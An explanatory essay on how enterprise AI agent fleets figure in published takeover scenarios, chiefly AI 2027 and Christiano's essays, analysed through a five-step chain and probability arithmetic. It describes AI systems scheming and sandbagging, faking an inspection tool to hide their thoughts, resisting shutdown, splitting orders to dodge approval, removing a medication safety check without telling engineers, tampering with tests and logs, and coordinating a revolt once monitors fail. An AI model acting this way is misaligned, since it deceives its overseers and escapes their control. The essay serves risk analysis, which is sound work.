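# Enterprise agent fleets in published AI takeover scenarios and stories

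## What an enterprise agent fleet is and the steps a takeover story needs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company's software. An enterprise agent fleet is the large group of agents, often copies of a few models, that organizations use for their own work and give access to their accounts and data. Such fleets play a part in many published stories of AI takeover, meaning an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress with specific dates, and in the researcher Paul Christiano's accounts of how AI might go wrong, businesses already rely heavily on AI by the time humans lose control.

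No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how hard the system's goals are, how complicated its surroundings are, how well it copes with the unexpected, and how far it can work without supervision. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) defines agents as AIs "capable and permitted to undertake complex actions with little supervision". Permission matters as much as capability in what follows, because an agent that training has made capable still gets its permission from the company that uses it.

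Products of this kind have been on sale for some time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent with a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveys 30 widely used products and sorts them into chat assistants with agentic tools, browser agents, and enterprise agents.

### A purchasing agent at a manufacturer

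A hypothetical maker of industrial pumps with 400 employees gives part of its purchasing to an agent. The agent can read the stock database, the production schedule, supplier price lists, old contracts and the purchasing department's mailbox. It can draft purchase orders, update expected delivery dates and write to suppliers from a company address, but it has no permission to edit suppliers' bank details or its own limits. It can spend up to €2,000 per order and €30,000 per month, and only with approved suppliers. A human buyer approves orders between €2,000 and €25,000, and the finance director signs anything larger.

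The stock of bearings falls below three weeks' supply. The agent checks the production schedule, gets quotes from three suppliers, compares price and delivery time, and places an order for €1,800 without asking anyone. Later it sends a proposed €14,000 order for steel castings to the buyer's queue. To do this, it needs a credential (a password, key or token that lets it act inside a system), a tool connection (a standing link to the stock database and the mailbox) and payment authority (permission to commit the company's money within limits).

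Official guidance recommends roughly this arrangement. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) advises organizations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints that require human approval. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists technical controls that include limits on writing to databases and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine proposes. The pump maker's buyer may have forty proposals in her queue before lunch, and if she approves each in a few seconds, the checkpoint will stop very few bad ones.

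An agent's written limits can also differ from its real ones for a mundane reason. Suppose the IT department gave the agent a copy of the buyer's account instead of building a narrower one. The agent's instructions forbid it to edit bank details, but its credential allows it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how protective barriers might fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between what an organization permits a system to do and what the system can actually cause. They add an indirect route, in which the system influences a person who has the authority to decide.

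The purchasing agent becomes part of a fleet once other agents work alongside it. The pump maker may run one for invoices, one for customer complaints and several that write software. Its suppliers may run sales agents, so when the purchasing agent negotiates the price of bearings, it may be negotiating with another copy of the same model.

### Developers, customers and what can go wrong

The developer is the company that trains a model and usually hosts it. The customer is the organization that puts the model to work as an agent, here the pump maker. Shavit and colleagues distinguish three roles: the model developer, the system deployer, who builds the product around the model, and the user. A manufacturer may be both deployer and user, or it may buy the product from a software firm.

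Their example shows why the division matters. A user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before purchases, the user could have kept the power to make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each of them can blame the others. In the pump maker's case, the developer shapes how the model tends to behave in every company that uses it, while the customer decides which accounts and how much money the model gets. Either one may be unable to apply a safeguard that the other controls.

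An agent is misaligned if its aims or habits differ from those its developer and user intended. It need not be secretive or ambitious. For example, training might reward the purchasing agent's model for finishing tasks quickly. If the agent then finds that a €5,000 order waits two days for approval, while three orders of under €2,000 each go through immediately, it might start splitting orders. This is misaligned behaviour, and an accountant who looks at the order history will find it.

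Scheming is a narrower term. An agent schemes when it deliberately hides misaligned aims so that it can pursue them later. A scheming purchasing agent would keep strictly to its limits, perhaps for years, because good conduct earns it wider access. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word for models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is aware of its own situation and somewhat more capable than humans. That figure is one philosopher's judgement, based on argument, and he also gives reasons for comfort. For instance, scheming may be a poor strategy for gaining power, and the extra reasoning it takes may make a model perform worse in training.

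Carlsmith also stresses that models that are not schemers can deceive. An agent that wants only a good score on today's task may lie to get it. A company that catches an agent in a single lie therefore can't tell from that alone whether the agent is a schemer. The difference affects how far the company can trust later tests, because a schemer would behave well on the tests meant to expose it.

### What a scenario is for

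A scenario describes how events could unfold, in order or with dates. Its author tries to make it plausible but doesn't have to think it the most likely outcome. A forecast gives the probability of an event, often by a deadline, and can turn out to be badly calibrated. A scenario is useful instead because its author has to say who gave the agents access, what the agents did with it and why nobody stopped them, and readers can check each of those claims.

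Each added detail makes a story more vivid and persuasive, but less likely to come true as written. Sienicki and Sienicki accept exploratory scenarios as useful when their assumptions are explicit, but insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. In his earlier work assessing the general case for AI takeover, Carlsmith admitted to a similar unease, because the picture he had drawn felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong.

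### The five steps

A story that goes from corporate agents to AI takeover needs five steps, and each raises a question that evidence can help answer.

1. Adoption: do companies deploy agents widely? One pump maker with one purchasing agent threatens nobody. The story needs agents throughout the economy, including in firms on which many others depend.
2. Authority: do the agents hold real authority? An agent that drafts orders for a person to check has much less of it than one that places them, and an agent with a borrowed administrator account may have more than anyone intended.
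3. Coordination: would copies in different companies act together? A faulty update that makes every copy double its orders on the same morning is a correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong at the same time for a shared reason. It could do great damage without any common purpose. Most stories of a seizure of power need the copies to pull in one direction, and to keep doing so when companies respond.
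4. Concealment: would nobody notice in time? The pump maker has auditors, suppliers who complain and a bank that queries odd payments. The agents' conduct would have to escape all of these, or look harmless until it was too late to act.
5. Irreversibility: could companies no longer withdraw the agents? The pump maker can cancel a credential in a minute. If it dismissed its buyers three years ago, though, it may have nobody who can run purchasing the next morning. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this situation, in which an organization keeps the legal right to switch a system off and lacks a workable alternative.

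For the last step, whole societies would have to lose the means of taking power back. A disruption that a company can recover from would not be enough, even if the company needed six painful months to rebuild its purchasing department.

Not every story uses all five. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because companies and governments replace them step by step, without a coordinated seizure of power. Such a story doesn't need secret plans or cooperation between copies, but it depends more heavily on adoption, authority and irreversibility.

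Earlier work also splits the takeover argument into steps. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the general case into six premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps those premises onto separate claims. Carlsmith's premises start earlier than the steps here, with whether anyone can build the relevant systems and has strong reasons to. Coordination, concealment and irreversibility mostly fall under his fifth premise, that misaligned power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

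### Three grades of evidence

Evidence on the five steps falls into three grades. The first is what researchers have measured in customers' deployments, through usage records, surveys of firms, and reports of incidents in which a working agent did harm. The second is what researchers have shown in tests or inside developers. A model forging an approval in a simulated purchasing department would count here, as would anything a developer observes among its own staff and agents. The third is argument with no observation of the behaviour itself, such as Carlsmith's 25% figure.

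The grades record where evidence comes from, which is only one part of its quality. A careful experiment can be more informative than a software vendor's survey of its own clients. But an experiment shows that a model can do something under the tested conditions. It does not show how often the same thing happens in ordinary offices, where the permissions, the tasks and the people watching are different, so moving from the second grade to the first always takes a further argument.

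Concealment is hard to detect from customers' records, which would show little misconduct whether agents hid it well or committed none. A clean record is evidence of good behavior only to the extent that the company had a real chance of catching the agent.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five steps has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is

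0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. A reader who finds every single step likely should still find the whole story unlikely. Now let one step fall to 10% and leave the others alone. The result drops to about 2.4%.

The least likely step deserves the most attention for two reasons. The whole story cannot be more probable than that step, so if the step has a 10% chance, the story has at most a 10% chance even if the other four steps are certain. Better evidence about that step can also change the total the most. Raising a 70% step to certainty multiplies the total by about 1.4, whereas raising the 10% step to 70% multiplies it by seven. If coordination is the least likely step, more evidence that companies are buying agents adds little to the story's probability.

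Carlsmith's 2022 report applies this method to his actual estimates. He assigned his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the premises before it. Multiplied together, they give about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Using low and high inputs moved the result between roughly 1% and 40%, and in May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. Because the estimates are this unstable, they are useful mainly for showing where two people disagree.

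Multiplying the probabilities is mathematically valid even if the steps aren't independent, provided each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. People find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. To judge the concealment step, they have to imagine a world in which agents run much of the economy and copies in different companies have already begun to act together. Models in such a world are probably very capable and good at hiding things. If the last three of the invented steps each deserve 90% for that reason, the total rises from 17% to about 36%. Carlsmith describes this bias and a second one. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to push the answer down. Reducing the argument to one or two premises tends to push the answer up, because it hides how many things must all go wrong.

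A defender of the takeover stories can also reply that there may be several routes. Agents might seize control through companies' finances, or through software and computing infrastructure, or humans might simply drift into dependence. Take three routes, each with the 17% chance from the first example. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all three fail. With the unrounded figure of 16.8%, that is

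1 − (1 − 0.168)³ ≈ 0.42,

or about 42%. The reply has force. Carlsmith regards his own figure as a lower bound for this reason, although he would add only a percentage point or two for routes that do not strictly fit his premises.

The three routes are probably not independent. All of them need companies to adopt agents and give them authority, so if businesses tightly restrict their agents, all three fail together. They may also involve the same few models, auditors and regulators. If the routes share their first two steps and are independent only in the remaining three, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 35%. If they share everything but the final step, it is about 23%, and if they are really the same route, it is 17% again.

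Shared causes can have the opposite effect within a single route. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards relying on the same model, data or infrastructure may fail together. If the pump maker checks its purchasing agent with a second copy of the same model, the second copy may add little protection.

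## AI 2027: what deployment to companies does in the plot

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American developer with a Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain's rivals start out three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain sells agents to companies from early on, and in 2030 an AI that its models helped to design kills almost everyone. The sales are only loosely connected to the killing, so this section describes the commercial releases separately from the research inside OpenBrain.

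*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. According to the online edition, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for human-level AI when they published, and their median dates were somewhat later. They also regard the story up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because until then they could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. Only Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini are released in that period; Agent-3-mini and Agent-5 come later.

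| Date in the story | Newest model inside OpenBrain | Newest OpenBrain model on general sale | Models that are scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | None |
| Late 2026 | Agent-1, improved | Agent-1-mini | None |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1-mini | None |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1-mini | None |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | None |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | Agent-4 |
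| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Agent-3-mini | Agent-4 and Agent-5 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5, now also advising officials | Agent-3-mini, plus software that Agent-5 designed | Agent-4 and Agent-5 |
| 2028 | Agent-5 | Agent-5 | Agent-5 |

### What companies buy in 2026 and 2027

The agents of mid-2025 are unreliable and expensive, and they ask before they buy anything. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that over the next few years, as agents become more reliable, people will get used to letting them make small purchases without asking. The pump maker's €2,000 limit is an example of this habit.

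OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026 because several competitors, one of them with a model that anyone can download, have caught up with its previous product. By then it has been using Agent-1 in its own research, which makes its search for better training methods 50% faster. AI 2027 compares Agent-1 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. It codes quickly and knows a great deal but is bad at long tasks. It flatters the researchers who test it, and in a few staged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task in order to get a better rating. Nothing in the story suggests that it does this as part of a longer plan. The release keeps OpenBrain ahead of its competitors and brings in money.

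In late 2026, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1 and easier to adapt to particular jobs. The stock market rises 30% that year, led by OpenBrain, the chip maker Nvidia and the companies that have best fitted AI assistants into their work. Junior programmers struggle to find jobs, while people who can supervise teams of AIs earn very well. OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026 but spends $40 billion on computing, so its customers don't cover the computing bill. They presumably matter as much for persuading investors to pay the difference as for the revenue they bring in.

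OpenBrain then sells no new products to other companies during the months in which its research speeds up from three times its normal pace to ten. It finishes a first version of Agent-2 in January 2027 and keeps it in-house, partly because its safety team has found that the model might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it escaped, and partly because the company wants to use it for research. About 200 employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, as do some Chinese spies, who soon help to steal it. When Agent-3 arrives in March, OpenBrain keeps it in-house too.

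Competition ends the pause in July, when other American developers release AIs nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They also lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because the President already backs OpenBrain. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a smaller model trained to imitate Agent-3 that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. It costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3, so serving customers takes little computing power away from research. Investors put large sums into startups that promise to disrupt almost every white-collar profession, and companies nearly stop hiring programmers. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024.

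This is the high point of corporate adoption before the plot turns, and the agents in the companies aren't conspiring. The AI Futures Project guesses that Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't work against its developer, and Agent-4 is the first to do so knowingly. It gives no separate guess for Agent-3-mini, but as a cheaper imitation of Agent-3, that model probably has the same faults, which include flattering users, covering up failures and dressing up weak results. Such an agent could lose an accounts department a lot of money without conspiring against it.

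The commercial success of Agent-3-mini also makes OpenBrain unpopular, which brings the story closer to a shutdown. 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. The public is already suspicious when a worried employee leaks a memo about Agent-4 in October 2027. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, some of them because of lost jobs.

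### Where the scheming starts

Agent-4 first runs in September 2027, as 300,000 copies inside OpenBrain. It does research, controls much of the company's daily operations and handles its cybersecurity. It plans to win trust by appearing aligned, then build a successor that serves Agent-4 and ignores OpenBrain's written rules. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered having it escape from its data centre, as in many older stories, but thought this less likely because an escape would probably attract notice and Agent-4 gains more responsibility by staying anyway.

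OpenBrain's older models and its safety team find evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is deceiving them. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that they had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Tools that read the model's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. With its rival DeepCent two months behind, a joint committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

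The story splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity eventually dies. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain then locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, questions isolated copies until their stories contradict each other, and shuts Agent-4 down. Companies outside OpenBrain have the same products on the day of the vote in both endings, so humanity's survival depends on a decision about how OpenBrain uses its own model.

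After the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and OpenBrain puts it to work internally in November. Its 400,000 copies share a memory, which lets them cooperate almost effortlessly. Copies working for separate companies might not share one. Agent-5 can read the company's messages and email. It learns what evidence would alarm the committee and what would reassure it, and supplies only the reassuring evidence. For instance, it builds a tool for inspecting AI models that gives correct results in every trial but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

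In December OpenBrain opens Agent-5 to cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress. Nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. It gives them excellent advice, though it slants some of it, and tells them which favours others might trade. It could perhaps stage a coup, but humans could still likely switch it off if they tried, so it works through existing institutions and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught. According to the AI Futures Project, December was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

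General release comes only after that, in 2028. Before the release, OpenBrain presents a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) showing that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. According to a footnote, this one is actually true. The safety case addresses whether criminals could misuse the product, which a corporate customer's lawyers would ask, but not whether the product has aims of its own.

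The public version of Agent-5 is well liked, which Agent-3-mini never was. The economy grows enormously, the government shares out the proceeds on Agent-5's advice, and people who lose their jobs are happy to go. Those who had warned of disaster are ridiculed. Meanwhile, the AIs in the United States and China each tell their own government that the other country is building terrible weapons, and both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual rules don't apply. Agent-5 directs the construction workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

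Companies play little part as customers in the rest of the race ending. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace treaty under which Consensus-1, a successor that they design together and that serves them, will replace them both. The robot economy spreads until it needs the land people live on, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons.

### Whether the plot needs its customers

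The commercial releases earn OpenBrain money at first and later create dependence and goodwill. Industry then supplies the factories, but Agent-5 gains control through OpenBrain and the government. Agent-4 would still get to build Agent-5 if any one of these releases were removed from the plot. Without Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini, OpenBrain would have less money and might lose its lead to a rival with the same problems. Without the sale of Agent-3-mini, research on Agent-4 would have gone on as before, and the public would have been less angry in October. Without the public release of Agent-5, the factories would probably still be built, because military rivalry drives their construction.

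Some passages fit this reading less well. In December 2027, the last month in which control is still possible, people in business, media, government and the military can choose from a growing range of software products and small AIs designed by Agent-5. Ordinary companies are therefore using a scheming model's work before the point of no return. If those products contained backdoors, corporate deployment would be part of the seizure of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues never say that they do, although they mention such loopholes elsewhere, where the copies of Agent-5 that handle government secrets have covert ways to pass them to the other copies. The business products appear mainly as an impressive commercial success.

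A second awkward passage is a footnote explaining that Agent-5 is patient in December because humans still lead in physical capabilities and hold the nuclear weapons. The factories remove that lead during 2028 and 2029. If December was nevertheless the last real chance, the reason must be political. By 2028 Agent-5 advises the people who would have to give the order, and almost none of them want to give it. That claim about what officials would do is less certain than a claim about robots. A government that changed its mind in the spring of 2028 would still have had armies, and there would still have been few robots. Industry therefore contributes more to irreversibility, the last of the five steps, than the December date implies. In the early stages, the zones even depend on ordinary businesses for goods the robot economy can't yet make.

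The takeover can also be said to begin in an enterprise agent fleet, because OpenBrain is itself a company. It has given hundreds of thousands of agents access to its code, mail and network security, and its managers find it increasingly hard to check the agents' work. The first four steps all take place there. Unlike the pump maker's fleet, OpenBrain's can train the next model. A purchasing agent with all of the pump maker's passwords could ruin the company, but it would have no way to shape its successor's aims.

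Observations from inside real AI developers are relevant to the central mechanism of AI 2027. Figures on how many firms have bought agents are relevant to OpenBrain's income and how much people come to depend on the company, but these figures could be very high without making the decisive part of the plot more likely.

### Friction, and a claim about lobbyists

AI 2027 describes many obstacles in the early years. Agents bungle tasks in 2025, and few people use the personal assistants. The Department of Defense begins to buy from OpenBrain in late 2026, but its procurement rules slow the work. OpenBrain later runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times their speed. This makes its progress in training methods only four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and faster coding helps less and less.

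Most of the friction in deploying AI is gone by December 2027. Agent-5's new business software resembles the dot-com boom squeezed into a month, except that everything works as promised. The story shows no company reviewing the software's security or migrating old supplier records, and researchers dispute whether real firms could adopt anything so fast. Governments waive red tape in the economic zones, and military commanders overcome their discomfort at removing humans from decisions because they fear China. Drug approval remains an exception. AI 2027 describes the American regulator's pace as excruciatingly slow, though new medicines move through it faster than ever before.

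The plot depends little on how quickly companies adopt the agents. Taking three more years to adopt Agent-3-mini would delay some revenue and a good deal of unemployment. Delays among officials would matter far more. If cabinet members took a year to start relying on Agent-5, the committee would have another year to find the faked tool.

The AI Futures Project argues that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 had only the political and strategic skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. This is its reply to the many readers who doubt that an AI could talk a government out of its power. The people Agent-5 has to convince already half believe it, they are busy with China, voters and jobs, and every month without an accident strengthens its case. The reply is quite convincing as a point about politics, since ordinary lobbyists get a great deal from governments that are inclined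 to agree with them.

The reply covers only persuasion, though. No lobbyist could build a fake instrument that fools every expert who tests it, or design factories generations ahead of existing ones. Even if Agent-5 can be less persuasive, the plot still needs it to be superhuman at engineering and at deceiving technical staff.

### Two later scenarios from the same group

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the dates of *AI 2027* and changes two assumptions. OpenBrain leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month, and Agent-4 fights back when humans try to shut it down. Close competition brings strong models to market sooner. In the spring of 2027, some executives object that serving customers wastes computing power needed for research, but others win the argument by saying that whoever sells first will get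 the revenue and investment. The new agents can automate a large share of software engineering and other remote work, and companies hand whole operations over to them.

One customer, a hospital network, asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update a software library in the system that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely triggers, because the system runs faster without it. Weeks later, under heavy load, extra doses get through and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the logs that the model had identified the possible overdose and didn't mention it to the engineers. The model behaved this way because its training had rewarded speed and never included the conditions that led to the deaths, not because it was scheming.

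The accident leads NeuroMorph to withdraw the model and raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Congress responds by requiring developers to submit their leading models for national security tests and providing $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph's improved detection methods help Elaris produce a mostly aligned model. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the government is more willing to act than in the original story and orders the model shut down.

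The scenario's author concludes that external deployment probably lowers the risk of humans losing control, because it shows society what the models can do. In terms of the five steps, corporate use makes concealment harder. But much depends on the details of the accident in his scenario. The deaths were visible, investigators could trace them to one update, the logs were legible, and the developer examined its own product closely. A reader who commented on the scenario doubted that four deaths would hold the public's attention and guessed that it would take about ten thousand. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, found the later events, which end in a treaty, a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he has seen similar turns in the group's exercises.

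Agent-4 takes little interest in companies. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and later puts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, online for anyone to run. It wants governments to host it, since they have most of the computing power and the weapons. It also lets corporations and criminal gangs use it, because it sees little harm in that. Over a dozen countries host it, but it and its Chinese ally put their chance of takeover at only 10%, and they settle for a secret deal that leaves them three quarters of space.

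Customers appear once more when a treaty reduces their access to AI. To enforce it, governments switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for some months. Only 13% had been serving users, so inspectors can protect part of that service, but developers still ration access and withdraw their most expensive models. The economy falls into disarray, and some people fear complete collapse. The world still manages without most of its agents for a while, and the treaty survives.

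The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a takeover by a human, the CEO of OpenBrain. It assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check afterwards which goals an AI has, and that one company is far ahead. The group's members put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that the AIs themselves don't take over. In August 2027, the CEO claims to be investigating spies and gets a few compliant employees to give him the access he lacks. He switches off some monitors, and copies of Agent-3 that comply with every request retrain the company's models on doctored data. Agent-4 is secretly loyal to him from the start and makes Agent-5 loyal to him too.

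That puts him in what AI 2027 calls an essentially winning position, more than a year before Agent-5 spreads through the economy in late 2028. He spends part of that time getting rid of competitors. Their AIs limit what Agent-5 could do undetected once customers are using it, so he and Agent-5 persuade the government to merge all American projects into his. The rivals get one chance to audit Agent-5 with their own AIs, and it fools them.

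Deployment outside the company lets Agent-5 act on its hidden loyalty to the CEO. It runs the algorithms of most social media sites, or writes the code that the companies use, and quietly promotes good news about the CEO and buries bad news. It advises ambitious people everywhere and sabotages the CEO's rivals at important moments. The military asks it to develop simpler AIs for autonomous weapons, and it leaves weaknesses in them that the Pentagon fails to find. Unlike in *AI 2027*, the agents inside other organizations work against the organizations that use them, because a man at the developer with too many administrator permissions determined their loyalty. The AI Futures Project thinks a suitably worried government could prevent this more easily than misalignment. It recommends oversight of everyone who works at such a company, and a footnote adds that the CEO, too, should have only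 the access his job requires.

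## Stories in which widely deployed agents turn on the organizations they work for

In *AI 2027*, the agents that decide humanity's fate work for the company that made them. The second part of an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), describes AI systems working across the whole economy. They earn money for companies, advise governments and help enforce the law, and they do it well. Society comes to depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Systems that had been seeking influence all along then have little reason to keep cooperating. The first part of the essay is a separate story, in which systems pursue the targets people set them and the results are still bad.

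Of the later stories, Holden Karnofsky's comes closest to Christiano's setting. In the stories by Ajeya Cotra, Joshua Clymer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, companies' agents have a small part or none, and the developer's own computers matter far more. All of these stories are arguments in narrative form, so they belong to the third grade of evidence.

### Useful until recovery is impossible

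In Christiano's account, developers train AI systems by trying out a huge number of behaviors and keeping the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because it needs a good score to be deployed. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They may be common among the possible results, because influence is useful for many different goals and the developer's intended goal is one narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system may learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to fake one.

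That second consideration only partly reassures him. A clever system with a rough idea of its goal can raise its score either by understanding the goal better or by caring slightly more about influence, and nothing in training favors the first. He thinks it is very plausible that influence-seeking appears by default and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

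The argument also covers agent fleets that no single training run produced, because Christiano counts trial and error along with formal training. Suppose the pump maker's engineers rearrange their agents every month and keep whatever arrangement raises profits. If profits happen to rise whenever the purchasing agent has more data and a larger budget, the company will keep giving it more of both, and the agent could end up running the firm without anyone having decided that it should.

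For years the influence-seeking systems behave well because doing so gains them influence. Occasionally there is a disaster, such as when an automated corporation takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. People generally understand the danger by then but can't say how large it is, and fixing it would be expensive, so they wait for a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

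Monitoring doesn't solve the problem in this story, because a monitor has to understand more than the influence-seeking agents it is looking for. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, only other AI systems can do the monitoring, and the same pressures shaped them too. If a company rewards agents that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way for an agent to gain influence.

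Christiano expects the systems to turn during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, once society can no longer recover from a correlated failure of automated systems. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock, which makes it worse and pushes other systems into conditions their training never covered. People panic, and their institutions begin to break down too. The collapse leaves behind capable, influence-seeking systems that people can't get rid of, but it might otherwise look like the ordinary collapse of a complicated system.

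Some systems in this sequence fail by accident and others seize an opportunity. The story depends on enough systems doing the latter, but the 2019 essay says little about how they would recognize the moment to act. A war or a blackout would help, since every system could observe it at about the same time.

Christiano also describes a version without any visible collapse. Military leaders give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out, and their response depends on the same automated institutions. A commenter on the essay complained that its wording led readers to overlook the force involved. The commenter argued that every army worth anything would be robotic by that stage, so the AI systems would control military power that humans could not overcome. This correction is useful for thinking about corporate agents, because purchasing and accounting software could paralyse an economy,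 but a government that still commanded soldiers could start to rebuild one. Christiano's account of irreversibility relies on his fleet including the police and the military.

### Why many systems would fail together

One misbehaving agent is a small problem in a world full of agents, because the others can stop it or tell a person. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to an AI safety workshop, Christiano (2023) tries to explain how a takeover could happen despite this. He assumes that AI is already everywhere before anything bad happens. It designs and runs warehouses, factories and data centres, writes most code, handles complicated lawsuits, makes most trades and runs most investment firms. It would also fight any war. Humans still act in these fields, but AI advisers explain what is going on.

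People in such a world can't follow the details of what the agents do, so they judge the agents by results and mostly use AI to watch AI. Christiano considers neither practice bad in itself. Even in the futures he considers good, AI systems could take over if they all wanted to, but people don't give them that ability until they have good reason to trust them. He said that humanity would probably have been fine even if all the deep learning systems that existed in early 2023 had turned hostile at once.

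Judging an AI system by its results can teach it to tamper with them. Christiano lists ways of doing so, from mild to extreme. The system might flatter the person who rates it, write code that breaks the tests meant to check it, or produce false logs. It might replace the software engineers use to log in to a server, so that they can't find out what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems act together to remove humans' ability to give them a bad rating. When an audience member asked why a system would keep going further, Christiano agreed that it might not. Limited tampering tends to get caught and punished, which might teach the system either to behave or to misbehave only when nobody can catch it. He couldn't say which was more likely.

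Suppose the most capable systems have all learned the second lesson, because developers trained them in similar ways. Each would still do badly by rebelling alone. Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, in which people join if they expect others to join. The logic is easy to see with invented numbers. Say that a system gains 10 from taking part in a successful takeover, loses 5 from taking part in a failed one, and gets 0 if it stays out. If *p* is the chance that enough others take part, joining is worth

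10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5,

which is positive only when *p* is above one third. If every system puts *p* at 5%, none rebels, and all of them look well behaved. If a war raises every estimate to 40%, all of them rebel. Their aims are the same on both days.

Christiano mentions three things that could change the estimates. A shock such as a war makes it harder for humans to notice and correct problems. If a few systems misbehave early, human control looks weaker and others join in. Systems could also tell one another that it is time to act. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer early rebels it needs, so the peace becomes less stable as AI becomes more capable and more widespread.

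One person at the talk asked whether AI systems in a single country might revolt first. Christiano replied that this depends on the systems' goals. A system that places a high value on controlling one computer for thirty seconds will misbehave early and locally, which gives people excellent evidence of the problem. The danger is that developers then train the next systems not to repeat that particular behaviour. If those systems learn that only a very large offence is worth committing, the small offences will stop. Christiano said he would be surprised if the warning sign were AI taking over a whole country, but he expected some crazy behaviour before any catastrophe. He also thought laboratories had a very good chance of demonstrating the problem if it is real.

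He put the chance of outcomes like these at tens of percent rather than calling them very likely. He also thought that removing almost any single element of the talk would leave some risk. This makes his position harder to test than the story alone, because evidence that agents in different companies don't cooperate would weaken the scenario but leave his wider worry unresolved.

A single AI might also gain control of many companies legally, through mergers. A commenter on the 2019 essay suggested that firms managed by AI could merge more easily, since copies of an AI can avoid many of the coordination problems of human organizations. Some countries might forbid such mergers, but others might allow them to compete, until one AI ran an entire economy and turned on its owners. Christiano replied that this could make matters worse, but that he wanted to show what failure looks like under business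 as usual, so that readers could separate doubts about the basic risk from doubts about what might aggravate it.

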